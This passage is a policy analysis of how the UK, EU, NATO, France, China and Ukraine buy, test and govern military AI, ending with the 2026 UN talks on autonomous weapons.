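There is little outside evidence on how well teams follow this procedure. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) came out two months after the directive, too early to judge it. The committee described a "say-do gap" between the ministry's statements about AI and its actions. In 2022 the ministry's AI strategy required each part of defence to respond with plans within six months. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy, and witnesses knew of few systems that had got beyond small experiments.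 The committee left the ethics of lethal force to a House of Lords committee, which had reported before JSP 936 existed.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the fullest account of the directive's first year. It summarises statements from senior officers in 17 organisations and describes the work as "formative". All the officers reported difficulty finding qualified staff. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned that without these, organisations might duplicate each other's work.

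These admissions make the report more credible, but it omits how many systems the organisations assessed, rated critical or rejected. The senior officers don't test or certify systems, so their statements mainly show whether an organisation has a process. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page for the ministry's AI ethics cards, lists the risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can't check how a team would choose between "major" and "severe".

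CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the UK has had a faster process for buying software and AI, meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award, though that average presumably includes ships and aircraft.

But CSIS found that the duties to monitor and retest models hadn't yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard clauses on intellectual property cover patents, designs and technical documents, not training data or model weights. A team could therefore be required to retest a model after an update but have no right to the data it needs from the supplier.

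The ministry's AI Model Arena, which opened in March 2026, tests competing models on realistic missions and hostile inputs. CSIS wants the ministry to make the arena permanent and connect its results to monitoring after purchase. Officials currently have no defined way to use a model's arena results to decide when its performance in service is poor enough to warrant retesting.

British officials could also face a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on use can clash with operational needs after a fast purchase. JSP 936 tells contracting teams to consider data rights and long-term support, but it doesn't settle who may restrict a lawful military use.

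### The EU's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private companies as well as armed forces. Lawmakers reasoned that national security remains each member state's responsibility, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

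A system with civilian uses is harder to place. Suppose a company makes software that finds vehicles in drone video:

- **An army buys a version made only for targeting.** The Act doesn't apply.
- **The army lends it to a border police force for a month.** The Act covers the police use, even though it is temporary. The police have to make sure that the system complies.
- **The company sells the same system to armies and police forces.** The company has to comply with the Act, but an army's military use remains outside it.
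- **An army buys a product that the company designed for traffic surveys.** The Act still covers the civilian product, but not the military use.

The exclusion makes sense for rules written with employers and banks in mind, but it means no EU law sets a minimum accuracy for a targeting system. Accuracy must instead be governed by national rules and the law of war, and the law of war doesn't specify error rates either.

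### NATO's principles and its purchase of Maven

In 2021 NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles are political commitments, and each country decides how to apply them. JSP 936 describes Britain's principles as closely aligned with NATO's. It also mentions a NATO review board that was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which would give buyers more specific criteria to test against.

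NATO took six months from outlining its requirement to buying Palantir's Maven Smart System, a finished product, making the purchase one of the fastest in its history (DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*). Its communications agency completed the deal on March 25, 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO's operational command planned to start using the software within 30 days. By August it had deployed the system, and staff at a training centre in Norway were learning to use it in exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

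US commands already relied on Maven, so NATO didn't have to wait for a prototype. The US experience is useful evidence, but NATO's staff work in multinational headquarters with different data and different rules for sharing it. The six-month figure doesn't show how much NATO tested the software under those conditions, but the exercises could test it.

NATO didn't disclose the price. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) pointed out that NATO chose American software during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Palantir develops, delivers and installs the system, so NATO depends on one company for most of the work. A US decision about a model supplier, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, could also force NATO to replace part of its own system. NATO's announcements don't make clear which language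 models its version uses.

### France builds its own

France has tried to avoid this kind of dependence. In 2024 the armed forces ministry created AMIAD, an agency that develops AI for all the services and reports to the minister. AMIAD has its own engineers and a classified supercomputer, so it can train models on secret data without using a commercial cloud. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI, whose models it can run on infrastructure under French control.

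France is only partly independent of US suppliers. The French telecoms company Orange built the supercomputer with the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and the machine uses Nvidia chips. The ministry can keep it running if a US supplier withdraws, but might struggle to expand it. France has also become more dependent on Mistral, though its government has more influence over a French company than over Anthropic or Palantir.

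Engineers who work for the state can inspect and retrain a model without negotiating for access, but they may be reluctant to tell a minister that their own agency's model is worse than a foreign one. France could guard against this by testing AMIAD's models and commercial ones on the same secret questions and having a different organisation mark the answers.

French officials say that France won't develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but is willing to develop weapons that have some autonomous functions and stay under a commander's control.

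### What Chinese procurement notices reveal

China publishes little about how its military tests AI, so researchers study the procurement notices that military units post. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology firms founded after 2010, rather than state-owned defence companies.

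*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses a larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still leading suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership.

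Both studies suggest that China's military buys AI from a wide range of companies. They show much less about what it can do with that AI:

- The most secret purchases probably don't appear in public notices.
- Researchers have to decide what counts as "AI-related", and sellers have a reason to use the label freely.
- A contract award doesn't show that the product arrived, worked or reached a combat unit.
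- A company that reports no state ownership can still depend on the state for money or customers.

The two samples also can't show growth, because the first covers equipment contracts over part of one year and the second covers a wider set of awards over two years.

Chinese officials say that people must keep control of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among the countries that want new law on autonomous weapons, but "on use only", which would leave China free to develop them. In papers for the UN talks, China has described the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. One feature of these weapons is that nobody can stop them once they start, so a weapon with a working off switch might escape a ban even if nobody had time to press it.

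Procurement notices can't confirm or refute these statements. A contract for image-recognition software doesn't show whether an officer approves each strike. Researchers would need operating procedures or exercise records to find out, and China doesn't publish these.

### Buying during a war

Ukraine has had much less time for peacetime procedures. The House of Commons Defence Committee reports that some Ukrainian drones use AI to fly and find targets where jamming cuts the link to a pilot. Palantir told the committee that Ukraine had proven AI for operational planning within 18 months of Britain's 2022 strategy listing it as a future capability. Palantir sells such software, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

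Ukraine also lets front-line units choose some of their own equipment. Drone units earn points for strikes that officials confirm from video, and spend them in an online government market. Within weeks, successful units can get more of what works. Manufacturers also learn quickly which products soldiers want.

As a test, though, the scheme has the same weakness as other field data. It rewards confirmed hits, so a unit has no reason to submit video of a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle. An army that copied the scheme could also award points for reporting failures. Ukraine's urgency is a good reason to accept a drone that often misses, though a weaker one if the drone often hits civilians.

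### Four systems compared

| | Who tests | Legal review | Public records | Dependence on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Project teams, with a separate team for verification | Treaty duty for weapons; legal advice for all projects under JSP 936 | The directive and a yearly summary, without results for each system | Ten companies receive 39 per cent of the procurement budget |
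| France | The state procurement agency has its own test centres | Treaty duty for weapons | Policies and budgets, but few test results | French models, American chips |
| China | Not public | Treaty duty for weapons; results not public | Procurement notices, with gaps | Mostly domestic, including many private firms |
| NATO's Maven purchase | Not public | Mainly the duty of member states | Announcements, without the price | One American company |

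None of the four has a public equivalent of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. British and French legislators who want to know how well a weapon works mostly have to ask the ministry that bought it.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that studies, develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, France, China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel haven't, though the Pentagon requires similar reviews under its own policy. Countries don't have to publish the results, and they can disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review.

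### The UN talks at the end of 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Since 2014, countries have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. An expert group had until 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript.

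The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The agreement left open whether the accord would be binding.

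In UN talks on autonomous weapons, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ*, 2026, a Greek report).

Other counts of support measure different commitments. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution that asked the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots (2025)), though voting for that resolution is easier than promising to accept a ban.

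Separate summits on responsible military AI have also lost support among the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China didn't endorse the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of these documents is legally binding.

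The law of war still applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty want rules that are easier to apply before an attack, such as a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet isn't. American and Russian officials want more freedom to develop the technology, and a country that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to stay out of a treaty.

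Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. No single country could then block a text. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. A weaker agreement that included them might affect more weapons. It could, for example, require every party to test for unintended attacks and report the results to the others.
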